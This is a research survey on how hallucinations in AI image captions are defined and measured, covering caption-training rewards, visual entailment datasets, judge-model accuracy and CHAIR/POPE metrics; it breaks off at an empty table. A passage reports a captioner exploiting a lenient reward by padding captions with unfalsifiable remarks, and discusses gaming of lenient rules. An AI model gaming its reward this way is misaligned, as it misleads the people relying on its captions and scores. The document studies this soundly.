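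A compromise is to count errors first and classify them afterwards. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition based on SHEEP in which programs estimate the probability that each character of an answer belongs to a hallucination, and then name the type. The leaderboard has one score that ignores types and another that includes them. An evaluator could likewise count every unsupported object and then label each one contradicted or unverifiable, so that disagreement about the label would not change the total.

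The reply also depends on a single label being easy to apply, but the 70% agreement in SHEEP suggests otherwise. Part of the difficulty is that researchers who use one label must still decide whether it covers unverifiable objects, and they decide differently. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026), annotators marked an answer incorrect if visual evidence was absent or contradictory, and pairs of annotators agreed on 77.5% of judgements. *SAVAA* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as a judge, with instructions to count an object as an error only if the image gives strong evidence that it does not exist. The letters in the drawer are an error under the first rule but not under the second. Even within SHEEP, the prompt for the Gemma 3 judge defined hallucination as information that contradicts the image, while the human annotators used the wider definition.

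*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training captioners, prompts a judging model to count an added claim as a hallucination if it describes something "NOT visible in the image", but not if the claim can't be verified from the image. A claim about letters in a closed drawer meets both conditions, so the instructions conflict.

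## The case for allowing well-supported inference in captions

Suppose a photograph shows a building covered in scaffolding. Describing the building as under construction tells a blind reader more than listing poles and planks, although the construction has to be inferred from the scaffolding. On this third view of hallucination, a caption may include an inference as long as something visible in the image justifies it.

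On this view, a caption may include a neutral claim if the claim is likely to be true given everything the image shows. A caption for a picture of a kitchen may mention the sink just outside the frame, but not the letters in the drawer.

This also answers much of the argument from the blind reader. In the earlier example, a captioner named 90 visible objects and ten guesses, and only four of the guesses were right. If it instead made ten guesses that were each 95% likely to be right, about 99.5 of the 100 objects would be correct. A reader who trusted them all equally would overrate each guess by less than five percentage points, compared with 54 before. But this works only if the captioner can tell good guesses from bad ones.

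People can usually link an inference to what prompted it. Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, asked online workers to draw boxes around clues in 103,000 images and write what each clue suggested. For example, a 20 mph sign suggests a residential street even if the picture shows no houses. The workers wrote 363,000 inferences and rated 31% of them definite, 51% likely and 18% possible. Other workers reviewed 17,000 of the inferences and judged 97.5% acceptable, though nobody checked them against the actual scenes. When a person had to match the inferences for an image to the right boxes, 92.3% of the matches were correct, compared with about 30% for random guessing.

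Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) go further in *HallE-Control*, writing that "not all hallucination is bad". Their captioner has a setting that controls how freely it names inferred objects. But they trace those objects to associations between words, so they could include a fork named only because "fork" and "broccoli" often appear together. The view discussed here is stricter because it requires evidence in the picture.

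### Pointing to the thing or to the evidence

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, May 2026), a caption-training method from Apple researchers, turns this view into a rule for evaluating captions. A judging model accepts a claim only if it is true of the image and a person could point either to the thing itself or to visible evidence that justifies the claim "using ordinary world knowledge". Puddles justify "the road is wet", scaffolding justifies "under construction", and a wedding dress and veil justify "bride". "They are a family" and claims about what someone feels fail unless the evidence is unusually strong.

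They do not train the captioner with this rule, however. The training prompt requires something that a person can physically point to, and it lists "family" and "happy" as failures. That is practically a "visible only" rule. The training works as follows:

1. The captioner writes eight captions for an image. There are about 90,000 images, each with a reference caption by GPT-5-mini.
2. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, splits the captions into short claims.
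3. The judge's verdicts yield three scores. Precision (*P*) is the share of a caption's claims that are true and pointable. Recall (*R*) is the share of the reference caption's claims that the new caption states or reasonably implies. The language score (*L*) averages ratings of clarity, fluency and coherence, and drops to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.
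4. Each score is compared with its average μ over the eight captions and divided by its standard deviation σ. A weighted sum then gives the caption's advantage *A*:

$$A = 0.1\,\frac{P-\mu_P}{\sigma_P} + 0.3\,\frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R} + 0.3\,\frac{L-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}$$

5. Training makes captions with a high advantage more likely and captions with a low one less likely.

Under this reward, a sound inference lowers precision, and it raises recall only if the reference caption contains it too. Suppose nine of a caption's ten claims pass, and the captioner adds the correct inference that a carved pumpkin is a Halloween decoration. Precision falls from 90% to 82%. If the inference is one of 20 claims in the reference, recall rises by five percentage points. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may undervalue plausible inferences for this reason.

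They measured the results in four ways. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA tests whether a text-only model can answer questions about the image from the caption, and CapArena compares captions in pairs. Their own b-CapScore is the harmonic mean of its precision, recall and language scores. They judge precision by the looser evaluation rule. Each table cell gives the score before and after training.

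| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | b-CapScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.0 → 36.6 | 46.4 → 55.4 | −94.0 → −65.0 | 26.9 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 → 50.8 | 70.0 → 75.0 | −34.0 → −3.8 | 46.2 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 → 53.4 | 74.9 → 79.1 | 13.7 → 28.5 | 51.1 → 58.7 |

All three models improved on every measure, though they are small and still score well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 73.0 on b-CapScore. Because the training used the strict rule, these gains are not evidence for or against rewarding justified inference.

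### Comparing captions claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL*, also from May 2026, starts with Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger open model, fine-tuned on captions by Gemini 3 Pro. The fine-tuned model writes eight captions for each of 10,000 images. Gemini 3 Pro compares each caption with its own reference caption for the same image and lists the differences, such as the number of chairs. It then checks each difference against the image, so it can find errors in either caption or both.

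Every error gets a severity level. Matters of style are level 1, missing or incomplete details level 2, and false or invented content level 3, with weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Let *D* be the number of differences, *E* the weighted errors of the model's caption and *F* those of the reference. There are two versions of the reward:

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E-F}{1.6\,D} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E}{1.6\,D}$$

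If there are four differences, and the model invents an object while the reference omits a detail, the relative reward is 0.47 and the actor-only reward is 0.75. The relative reward encourages fuller captions because the model gains when it mentions something the reference missed.

The relative version raised the average score on Capability, a captioning benchmark, from 69.5 to 71.5. The object-counting score rose from 44.1 to 49.8, just above Gemini 3 Pro's 48.5. When the judge instead gave each caption a single overall mark, the average fell to 67.9 with a reference caption and 65.8 without one, as the model learned to avoid errors by writing less.

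In a separate diagnosis on 160 images with human captions, Gemini 3 Pro labeled each claim that contradicted or added to the human caption as verified, false or ambiguous, and only false claims counted as hallucinations. When training weighted serious errors more heavily (1, 1.5 and 2) instead of weighting all errors equally, the model's hallucinations fell from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption, but its omitted facts rose from 0.49 to 0.92.

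The training reward does not follow the diagnostic rule. The training judge has no "ambiguous" verdict and must mark one caption, both, or neither as right. The prompt allows hedged wording where the image is unclear, but it makes no such allowance for flat statements, and it lists "context_overreach" as a type of error. A flat claim that the image neither confirms nor rules out may therefore lower the training reward but have no effect on the diagnosis.

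The reward also penalizes hedging. A caption may use one phrase such as "possibly" or "might be" per 90 words, and each further one cuts the reward by about 10%, even when the image is unclear. A 180-word caption with three honest hedges would lose about a tenth of its reward. The penalty roughly halved hedging, from 1.75 to 0.89 phrases per 100 words, while hallucinations fell only from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption. So the reward discourages wording that would show readers which objects are guesses.

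### One pumpkin, three rules

Ye and colleagues use a photograph of a carved pumpkin at night as an example. The human caption describes a golden glow inside the pumpkin, a big open smile with one tooth, an orange light shining from the left and a thick cord in the background. The table applies three rules to some claims about the picture. The verdicts are based on the wording of the rules, not on a judging model's output.

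| Claim | Visible only | Visible evidence (*BalCapRL* evaluation) | Wrong only if false (*ClaimDiff-RL* diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carved pumpkin | accept | accept | accept |
| A light source inside the pumpkin | reject | accept | accept |
| A light source off to the left | reject | accept | accept |
| A candle inside the pumpkin | reject | doubtful | accept if "ambiguous" |
| A bowl of sweets just outside the frame | reject | reject | accept if "ambiguous" |
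| No visible mouth | reject | reject | reject |

The last claim comes from the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the picture contradicts it. The two light sources are the best cases for allowing inference, because the glow and the orange light leave little doubt that both exist, even though apparently neither is in view.

The candle is harder to judge. People traditionally put candles in carved pumpkins, but a small electric lamp could give the same glow, and the cord might be a sign of one. CapRL-3B, another captioner that Ye and colleagues tested, wrote "likely from an internal candle or LED light", which is about as much as the picture supports. Nothing visible suggests sweets, and the only reason to mention them is their association with Halloween.

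The *ClaimDiff-RL* instructions conflict, as described earlier, so the diagnostic verdicts on the candle and the sweets depend on whether the judge calls these claims ambiguous or false.

### Additions that nobody can disprove

A lenient rule could reward padding. Suppose a judge accepts eight of a caption's ten claims, and the captioner then adds five that the image can neither confirm nor rule out. If the judge accepts all five, precision rises from 80% to 87%. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* diagnosis, adding five ambiguous claims would not change the hallucination count, and a model that replaced every contradicted object with an unverifiable one would appear to have stopped hallucinating.

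Ye and colleagues found that a model exploits a gap of this kind. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B without requiring that its claims be things one could point to in the image, its CaptionQA score fell from 70.0 to 63.5. The same training with the requirement raised the score to 75.0. Without the requirement, the model filled its caption for a photograph of three stone blocks with remarks about "balance and harmony" and the beauty of nature, which no photograph could disprove.

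This is good evidence against dropping the requirement, but not against accepting visible evidence of something that is not itself visible. Ye and colleagues did not train a model with the looser *BalCapRL* rule, which also excludes remarks about atmosphere and gives a captioner no credit for an object just because the image doesn't rule it out. The padding objection therefore applies mainly to the diagnostic rule in *ClaimDiff-RL*. The risk with the *BalCapRL* rule is instead that a model might learn to offer weak evidence that the judge accepts.

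A captioner can also misread the evidence. Another of the example photographs shows a statue with a bird on its head and, according to the human caption, a stone hand reaching in from the left. CapRL-3B described a gloved hand and said it probably belonged to a gardener. That would be a fair inference from a gardening glove, but there was no glove. The captioner trained with *BalCapRL* also reported gloves, although it didn't mention a gardener. A judge therefore needs to check the clue as well as the reasoning, and a judge that also mistook the stone for a glove would have accepted the gardener.

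### Stereotypes that come with evidence

Stereotypes are part of what people regard as ordinary world knowledge. Hessel and colleagues showed 70 workers a bedroom with action figures on the bed, and many inferred that it was a boy's room, citing the figures as evidence. Asking for visible evidence therefore does not exclude this inference.

Human captions contain plenty of such inferences. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) lists unwarranted ones from a collection whose captions were supposed to describe only what the image shows. The most extreme case in a later comparison of languages, *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, was a German worker who described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) concludes that unwarranted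 inferences make such captions an unreliable basis for evaluation. This is a problem for any recall score, since a captioner can raise its score by repeating a stereotype from the reference.

Direct references to sex, race and similar characteristics seem to be fairly rare among inferences in general. Hessel and colleagues read a random sample of 250 and found that 243 did not refer directly to such characteristics, although the workers often assumed that someone was a man or a woman. Seven in 250 would amount to about 10,000 in the full collection, though not all of those would be stereotypes.

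The *BalCapRL* evaluation prompt is meant to exclude "weak social speculation", which normally rules out "family". But it allows "bride" based on a dress and "likely a chef" based on a hat and an apron. The boy's bedroom falls between these examples, so the verdict would depend on the judge, which may well have learned the same stereotypes from human writing. Ye and colleagues do not report testing for this.

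A narrower rule would accept inferred objects but not inferred identities. The stereotyped examples are all about who people are, whereas inferring a light inside the pumpkin depends only on how light behaves. But this rule would also exclude the word "bride", and a blind reader might then not learn that the photograph shows a wedding.

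## Can people and models tell contradiction from lack of evidence?

Counting contradicted and unverifiable objects separately requires annotators or judging models that can put the football in one group and the letters in the other. A rule that penalises only false claims requires the same skill. Visual entailment is the closest direct test of this skill, because a judge who finds that an image doesn't support a sentence must choose between "contradiction" and "neutral". People do this moderately well, but the small models that researchers have tested do it badly, at least when the false claim is plausible.

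### How the neutral label broke

SNLI-VE, the main dataset for visual entailment, was built from the text dataset SNLI. To create SNLI, online workers read a photograph's caption without seeing the photograph, then wrote one description that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Xie and colleagues later replaced each caption with its photograph and kept the original labels, producing 565,286 image-sentence pairs.

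A photograph shows more than its caption mentions, so a label that is right for the caption can be wrong for the photograph. Given only the caption "a chest of drawers in a bedroom", the sentences "there is a football on top of the chest" and "there are letters in the drawers" are both neutral, because either could be true. If the photograph shows no football on the chest, it contradicts the first sentence, while the second stays neutral. The dataset still labels both neutral, so its labels don't separate contradiction from lack of evidence, as captioning requires.

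Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, found that adding the photograph made about 31% of the neutral labels wrong in a sample of 527 pairs, against about 1% of the entailments and contradictions. The 1% somewhat understates the errors, since it leaves out labels that were already wrong for the text, including 16% of the contradictions. Some SNLI contradictions are merely unrelated to the caption. One pairs a caption about a surfer in a black wetsuit with a sentence about a woman trying to sleep on her bed. That sentence is false as a description of a surfing photograph, but the photograph doesn't rule out a woman asleep somewhere else. Labelling the pair a contradiction therefore assumes that the sentence describes what is in the frame rather than the wider scene.

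Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020), in *e-SNLI-VE*, corrected the labels of the nearly 12,000 neutral pairs in the validation and test sets. Three paid workers judged each pair, marked the words that decided their judgment and wrote an explanation. About 62% of the pairs stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions and 17% became entailments. In one pair that stayed neutral, the sentence describes a man cooking dumplings. The photograph shows him cooking, but a worker explained that it isn't clear enough to show what he is making, so the dumplings are an unverifiable object.

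The correction helped, but some labels remained in dispute. Do and colleagues checked 150 of the formerly neutral pairs and disagreed with 18 of the new labels (12%). They attributed 12 of these disagreements to ambiguity and six to workers' mistakes. They did not correct the much larger training set. A later correction, described in *e-ViL* (2021), changed 39% of the neutral labels. It also removed neutral pairs from the training data when the photograph's other captions seemed to show whether the statement was true or false.

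Even experts who know the definitions often disagree. When three of the researchers on the *e-SNLI-VE* project independently labelled 100 random pairs, all three agreed on 54, two agreed on 45, and each chose a different label on the remaining one. Any two of them agreed 69% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked labels at random. Much of the ambiguity came from emotions ("sad woman"), matters of taste ("the sign is ugly") and vague amounts ("many people"), which don't arise when the only question is whether an object is there. But one of their examples did involve an object, an American flag barely visible in the background. A viewer who spots it will choose entailment, and one who doesn't may choose neutral or even contradiction. The third question of the visibility test addresses this problem by asking whether the picture is clear enough to recognise the object.

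### The same five people, with and without the picture

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people disagree less when they see the photograph, which settles many things that a caption leaves open. Its dataset, VariNLI-VE, uses 225 SNLI sentences that were originally labelled neutral. Under the corrected image labels, a third of these are entailments, a third neutral and a third contradictions.

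Five people judged each sentence twice, first against the caption and later, with other items in between, against the photograph. Each time they chose a label, explained it in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In total, 21 annotators, mostly master's students and researchers, made 2,250 judgements. Three of them co-wrote the paper, but leaving out their answers did not change the main findings.

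The majority label changed for 51% of the sentences when people saw the photograph, but overall disagreement did not clearly fall. Riedler and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five people agree and about 1.52 when they split as evenly as possible among three labels. The average was 0.47 for captions and 0.54 for photographs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Disagreement fell for 63 sentences, rose for 85 and stayed the same for 77. All five people agreed on 105 sentences when they read the caption and on 92 when they saw the photograph. The full set of splits implies that two annotators chose the same label for a photograph about 69% of the time, the same rate as in the exercise by Do and colleagues.

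A picture can add disagreement. In one example, five people judged the statement that a hunter is posing with his dog. Given only a caption that mentioned a man, a gun and a dog, all five called the statement neutral. When they saw the photograph, two still chose neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting, not posing, and one chose entailment because he was evidently hunting. The picture supported one part of the statement and undermined another, and people weighted the parts differently. Judging a single object would avoid this problem.

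Other disagreements would also arise with objects. One annotator compared a caption with a sentence that placed the scene in Colorado, and chose neutral because the people "could be in Colorado". When shown the photograph, the same annotator chose contradiction because there was "no evidence it is Colorado". The label should have stayed neutral, since a lack of evidence is not a contradiction. Another annotator justified a contradiction label by noting that a girl's parents were absent from the image. This is right if the sentence describes what the picture shows, but if it describes the girl's situation, her parents may be out of frame. The guidelines defined the three labels but didn't say which reading to use.

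Mistakes like the one about Colorado seem to be uncommon. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations for 170 sentences where disagreement had changed in amount or kind. The annotator changed the label but kept the reason in only 14 pairs. In 157 pairs the label stayed the same while the reason changed, so two matching "contradiction" labels may rest on different evidence.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't reliably identify the doubtful cases either, because people on both sides of a split vote are often confident. Average confidence was 5.4 out of 6 for photographs on which everyone agreed, and still 4.8 where the vote was three to two.

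Most of the five-person majority's changes to the older corrected labels moved a sentence into or out of neutral. Of the 75 sentences previously labelled as contradictions, the majority kept 62 and moved 11 to neutral. People rarely mistake support for contradiction, but they do disagree about whether a sentence is contradicted or only lacks evidence.

### Thirteen models on the same sentences

Riedler and colleagues gave the same items to 13 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The models had to choose a label without first writing out any reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the human majority. For photographs, excluding eight ties leaves 57 entailments, 81 neutral sentences and 79 contradictions.

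| Model | Photographs: contradiction | Photographs: neutral | Photographs: entailment | Photographs: all | Captions: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 41.8 | 53.1 | 93.0 | 59.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.2 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 54.8 | 79.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.2 | 53.1 | 87.7 | 55.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 32.9 | 42.0 | 96.5 | 53.0 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 27.8 | 53.1 | 98.2 | 55.8 | 87.3 |
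| InternVL3.5-8B | 25.3 | 65.4 | 94.7 | 58.5 | 89.6 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 22.8 | 60.5 | 93.0 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 21.5 | 82.7 | 87.7 | 61.8 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 21.5 | 84.0 | 80.7 | 60.4 | 91.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-4B | 19.0 | 49.4 | 100.0 | 51.6 | 85.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 15.2 | 69.1 | 89.5 | 54.8 | 91.4 |
| Molmo2-4B | 12.7 | 76.5 | 84.2 | 55.3 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.8 | 55.6 | 87.7 | 45.2 | 71.5 |

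Every model did worst on contradictions. The best, InternVL3.5-2B, recognised 33 of the 79, and the worst, Gemma-3-4B, recognised three. Accuracy on neutral sentences was higher, ranging from 42.0% to 84.0%, but a model can score well there by answering "neutral" too often. Qwen3VL-8B and Molmo2-8B had the highest neutral scores, and each missed almost four in five contradictions. As a group, the models chose "contradiction" less often than people did and the other two labels more often.

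The caption scores also need caution, because most of the sentences are neutral when judged against a caption, and a model that always answered "neutral" could have scored up to 86%. But the mix of labels doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy from captions to photographs. Even on the 81 sentences that people judged neutral for the photograph, every model was less accurate with the photograph than with the caption, by between 12 and 42 percentage points.

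Suppose someone used Qwen3VL-8B to sort 100 contradicted objects and 100 unverifiable ones, and its accuracy carried over. It would label about 22 of the contradicted objects correctly and mislabel the rest as unverifiable or, worse, as correct. Even if it labeled every unverifiable object it got wrong as contradicted, it would report no more than 38 contradicted objects in total. If only false claims counted as hallucinations, most of the objects a captioner invented could then go uncounted.

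The judge model's uncertainty does little to identify the cases where people would differ. For photographs, its correlation with measures of human uncertainty was typically about 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. So an evaluator can't send only the answers the model is uncertain about to a human and trust the rest.

### Plausible falsehoods and obvious ones

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) seems to have found the reverse. It tested models on all 17,901 pairs in the SNLI-VE test set, and neutral was the hardest label. Its method trains a small classifier to choose the final label from 12 predictions made by two models. The classifier raised the share of neutral sentences correctly identified from 55.1% to 68.2%. Most errors involved neutral, and the models rarely confused contradiction with entailment.

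Part of the explanation is that this test set still has the old labels. If 31% of the neutral labels are wrong, a perfect viewer would match only about 69% of them, so 68.2% may be close to the ceiling. (The classifier also learned from training labels with the same fault, so it may have matched some of the errors.)

The contradictions in SNLI and VariNLI-VE also differ. In SNLI, workers wrote sentences that were definitely false given the caption, such as one about a cat when the caption describes a dog running along the surf. The contradictions in VariNLI-VE began as sentences that might be true, and only the photograph shows that they are false. Both studies used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, so the type of sentence probably explains more of the reversal than the choice of model does, though the prompts also differed.

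The objects that captioning models invent are mostly plausible. Rohrbach and colleagues found a caption that invented a fork, which fits with a plate of broccoli, so a judge has to look at the picture to reject it. VariNLI-VE is therefore the better guide to how a judge would handle caption errors, despite its size, but its percentages are not estimates for captions. Riedler and colleagues chose only sentences that the text neither confirmed nor ruled out, and these make claims about whole scenes, including actions and places, whereas a caption judge would often have to check a single noun.

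Breaking sentences into single claims doesn't necessarily make them easier to judge. Vethiappan and colleagues had the models judge each claim separately, then combined the answers by rule. Compared with judging the full sentence, this corrected 468 answers but made 644 correct ones wrong, a net loss of about 1% of the test set. Presenting the claims together as parts of one sentence worked slightly better than judging the full sentence. So a judge that sorts objects should probably see the whole caption, even if it gives a verdict on each object, because the caption may be the only indication of where the object is meant to be.

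A blank image is the clearest case of missing evidence. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) replaced photographs with black images and had Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, label sentences as "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". The natural answer is always "neutral". With one prompt, the model answered "neutral" in 15% of cases and "entailment" in 84%. With another, it answered "neutral" in 9% and "entailment" in 90%. For the sentence "the man is inside washing dishes", its explanation described the black image as showing a person standing in front of a sink.

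The two prompts differed only in the order of the labels, which also affected the model's answers for real photographs. The share of "entailment" answers rose from 57% to 83% when that label came last. With either order, the model chose contradiction for less than 10% of the pairs, although contradictions make up 39% of the data. Training it on the dataset raised overall accuracy from 44.5% to 83.3%, with the weakest results on the neutral label. Small models can therefore learn the task as the dataset defines it, but Pitta and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from patterns in the sentences rather than from using the images.

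### Stronger judges

None of these models is close to the most capable available, but using a larger model may not be enough to fix the problem. In the tests by Vethiappan and colleagues, a Qwen3-VL model with 32 billion parameters scored 76.5%, only two percentage points more than the 8-billion version. In VariNLI-VE, Gemma-3-27B recognised no more contradictions than Gemma-3-12B.

The best evidence on stronger judges comes from a related task. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked about 104,000 sentences, most from model-written captions, and models scored how well each sentence fit its image. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. On captions from eight models, Gemini 3 Pro averaged an AUROC of 79.8% and GPT-5 averaged 77.9%. GPT-5-mini, the judge in *SAVAA*, reached 73.4%,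 and GPT-4o reached 65.9%. The comparison did not include GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model that supplied the training scores for *BalCapRL*.

Better models are better at finding errors, but they are bad at finding their own. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 54.2% on captions it had written. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro judged a captioner that had learned from Gemini 3 Pro's captions. If the captioner picked up the same mistakes, the judge may have missed many of them.

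*HalDec-Bench* can't show whether the stronger judges can tell a contradicted object from an unverifiable one. Its annotators could answer "unknown", for instance when an object was too small to recognise or a sentence mentioned a smell, and Saito and colleagues excluded those sentences from the scoring as unreliable. That is sensible for a test of error detection, but it removes many of the unverifiable cases. Both top models date from 2025, and no published result seems to show how well the models of late 2026 distinguish contradiction from neutral.

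### Sorting the objects themselves

There also seems to be no published study in which annotators sorted the hallucinated objects in a set of captions into contradicted and unverifiable. Mickus and colleagues had people separate inventions from misdescriptions, which is a different division, and the checkers for *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* started from sentences that were already labeled.

It is hard to predict how well people would agree about objects. Judging objects avoids some of the vagueness that troubled Do and colleagues, but agreement can fall as the unit being judged gets smaller. For *Models See Hallucinations* (2023), three graduate students judged the factual accuracy of video captions. On one dataset, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.74 for whole paragraphs, 0.65 for sentences and 0.56 for single words. On a second dataset, it fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

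*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) comes closest to counting the two classes, in a small check where seven volunteers judged whether images supported individual claims from machine-written captions. They could answer yes, no or uncertain. Across three sets of captions, the percentages work out to 37 "uncertain" and three "no" answers out of 178. If "uncertain" mostly meant that the image left the claim open, unverifiable claims would be far more common than contradicted ones. But it may also mean that the volunteer couldn't make out the picture or wasn't sure what the claim meant. The claims also covered text and other details, not only objects.

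## What automatic caption measures count and what they miss

Most published hallucination rates for captions come from automatic measures. The best known is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. CHAIR counts all unsupported objects together. Later measures have fixed several of its faults, but none of those described here reports contradicted and unverifiable objects separately.

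### How CHAIR scores a caption

CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with a list of objects known to be in the picture:

1. It splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms for MSCOCO's 80 object categories. "Player" becomes "person", for example, and a rule for two-word names stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Words that aren't on the list have no effect.
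3. It collects the categories that are in the picture from two sources: MSCOCO's object labels, and any category words in the reference captions.
4. It counts a mentioned category as hallucinated if neither source contains it.

There are two scores, one for object mentions and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

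In one example, a captioner wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for an image with no bench. The caption mentions three categories (person, cell phone and bench), so its instance score is one third, and it counts as one hallucinated caption. Another captioner left out the bench and had an instance score of zero. The caption with the bench still scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to the reference captions, by 0.87 to 0.54.

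Rohrbach and colleagues needed both MSCOCO's object labels and human-written captions to identify the objects in an image, because CHAIR reported too many hallucinations with either source alone. The labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers leave out many objects that the labels include.

Ji and colleagues print the instance score with a different denominator, "all objects in ground truth". This is probably a slip, since they describe the score as the fraction of a caption's objects that are hallucinated. With that denominator, the bench caption would score 10% instead of 33% if the picture of the woman had ten annotated objects, and a caption that invented three objects for a picture with two real ones would score 150%. Dai and colleagues print the original formula but describe it as a proportion of "all golden objects", meaning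 the annotated ones.

### The chest of drawers again

CHAIR's 80 categories do not include chests of drawers, mirrors, letters or fans. Its synonyms come from an earlier list for a captioning model, and the version printed in *Neural Baby Talk* (2018) puts "football" under "sports ball", so CHAIR would presumably recognise the football and nothing else in the four captions.

The table compares this with a measure that recognises any object, assuming that the annotations list the chest but none of the additions. The drawers and the ceiling count as places, not as further objects.

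| Object added to the chest | Type of error | CHAIR's 80 categories | Open list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | contradicted | nothing recognised | 1 of 2 objects hallucinated |
| Football | contradicted | 1 of 1 hallucinated | 1 of 2 objects hallucinated |
| Letters | unverifiable | nothing recognised | 1 of 2 objects hallucinated |
| Fan | unverifiable | nothing recognised | 1 of 2 objects hallucinated |

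With the 80 categories, the four captions together have an instance score of 100% and a caption score of 25%, both because of the football. With an open list, each caption has an instance score of 50% and counts as hallucinated. A longer vocabulary catches the errors that the 80 categories miss, but it still doesn't separate the mirror and the football from the letters and the fan.

Because of the synonym list, guesses about people's roles also go uncounted. *Neural Baby Talk* maps "bride", "mother" and "policeman" to "person", so a caption that calls any woman a bride passes as long as someone is in the picture.

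### Whatever nobody annotated is absent

CHAIR counts an object in a caption as hallucinated if nobody annotated it in the image. This can include three kinds of objects: real objects that the annotators left out, objects that the image contradicts, and objects that the image can neither confirm nor rule out. Separating the last two would require information about which parts of the scene are clearly visible, which a list of objects doesn't include.

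The assumption is reasonable for the 80 categories because people labelled those objects systematically, but it becomes less reasonable as the vocabulary grows. Zhai and colleagues describe a photograph of a restaurant table for which the labels list one bowl and no plates, although four plates are visible. An open-list measure that relied on those labels would count a caption's mention of the plates as a hallucination.

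The annotations can also include objects that a viewer could hardly confirm. Zhai and colleagues found MSCOCO labels for a person with only their knees visible and for people behind a train window who are hard even for a human to count. Similarly, if the writer of one of the five reference captions assumed that a kitchen had a sink just out of view, CHAIR would accept "sink" from a model, even though the picture doesn't show whether there is one. Whether an unverifiable object counts as a hallucination therefore depends on what the annotators happened to write.

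### Rates in 2018 and now

In the 2018 tests, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions for the standard MSCOCO test images contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. Between 5.4% and 12.9% of object mentions were hallucinations, most often of a dining table.

Those captions averaged about nine words, and researchers now ask models for much longer ones. *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations* (2025) uses 500 MSCOCO images and the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail." *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same prompt and allows up to 512 tokens. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) reported instance scores of 10.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 14.2% for InstructBLIP, after a new method had cut the scores by about 35% on average. These rates are no lower than those of 2018, but both models date from 2023, and open-ended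 descriptions give them many more chances to make a mistake.

Caption length affects the caption score even if a model's accuracy per object stays the same. If each object has an independent 5% chance of being hallucinated, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and a caption with nine has a 37% chance.

The wording of the request also affects the measured hallucination rate. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues asked five models for a short caption and then a brief description of each image. For LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, the share of captions with a hallucination rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the average length rose from 64 to 91 words. For mPLUG-Owl, the share rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP stayed below 4% with both requests, but it wrote only about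 eight words each time.

### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed to avoid captions altogether. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks a model questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They chose 500 MSCOCO images with more than three annotated objects and asked six questions about each, three about objects that are there and three about objects that aren't. The absent objects come from one of three rules:

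- *random* picks any category missing from the image
- *popular* picks the missing categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset
- *adversarial* picks the missing categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image

The main score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that get a "yes". The last column shows the percentage of adversarial questions that the model answered "yes"; the correct answer is "yes" for 50% of them.

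| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
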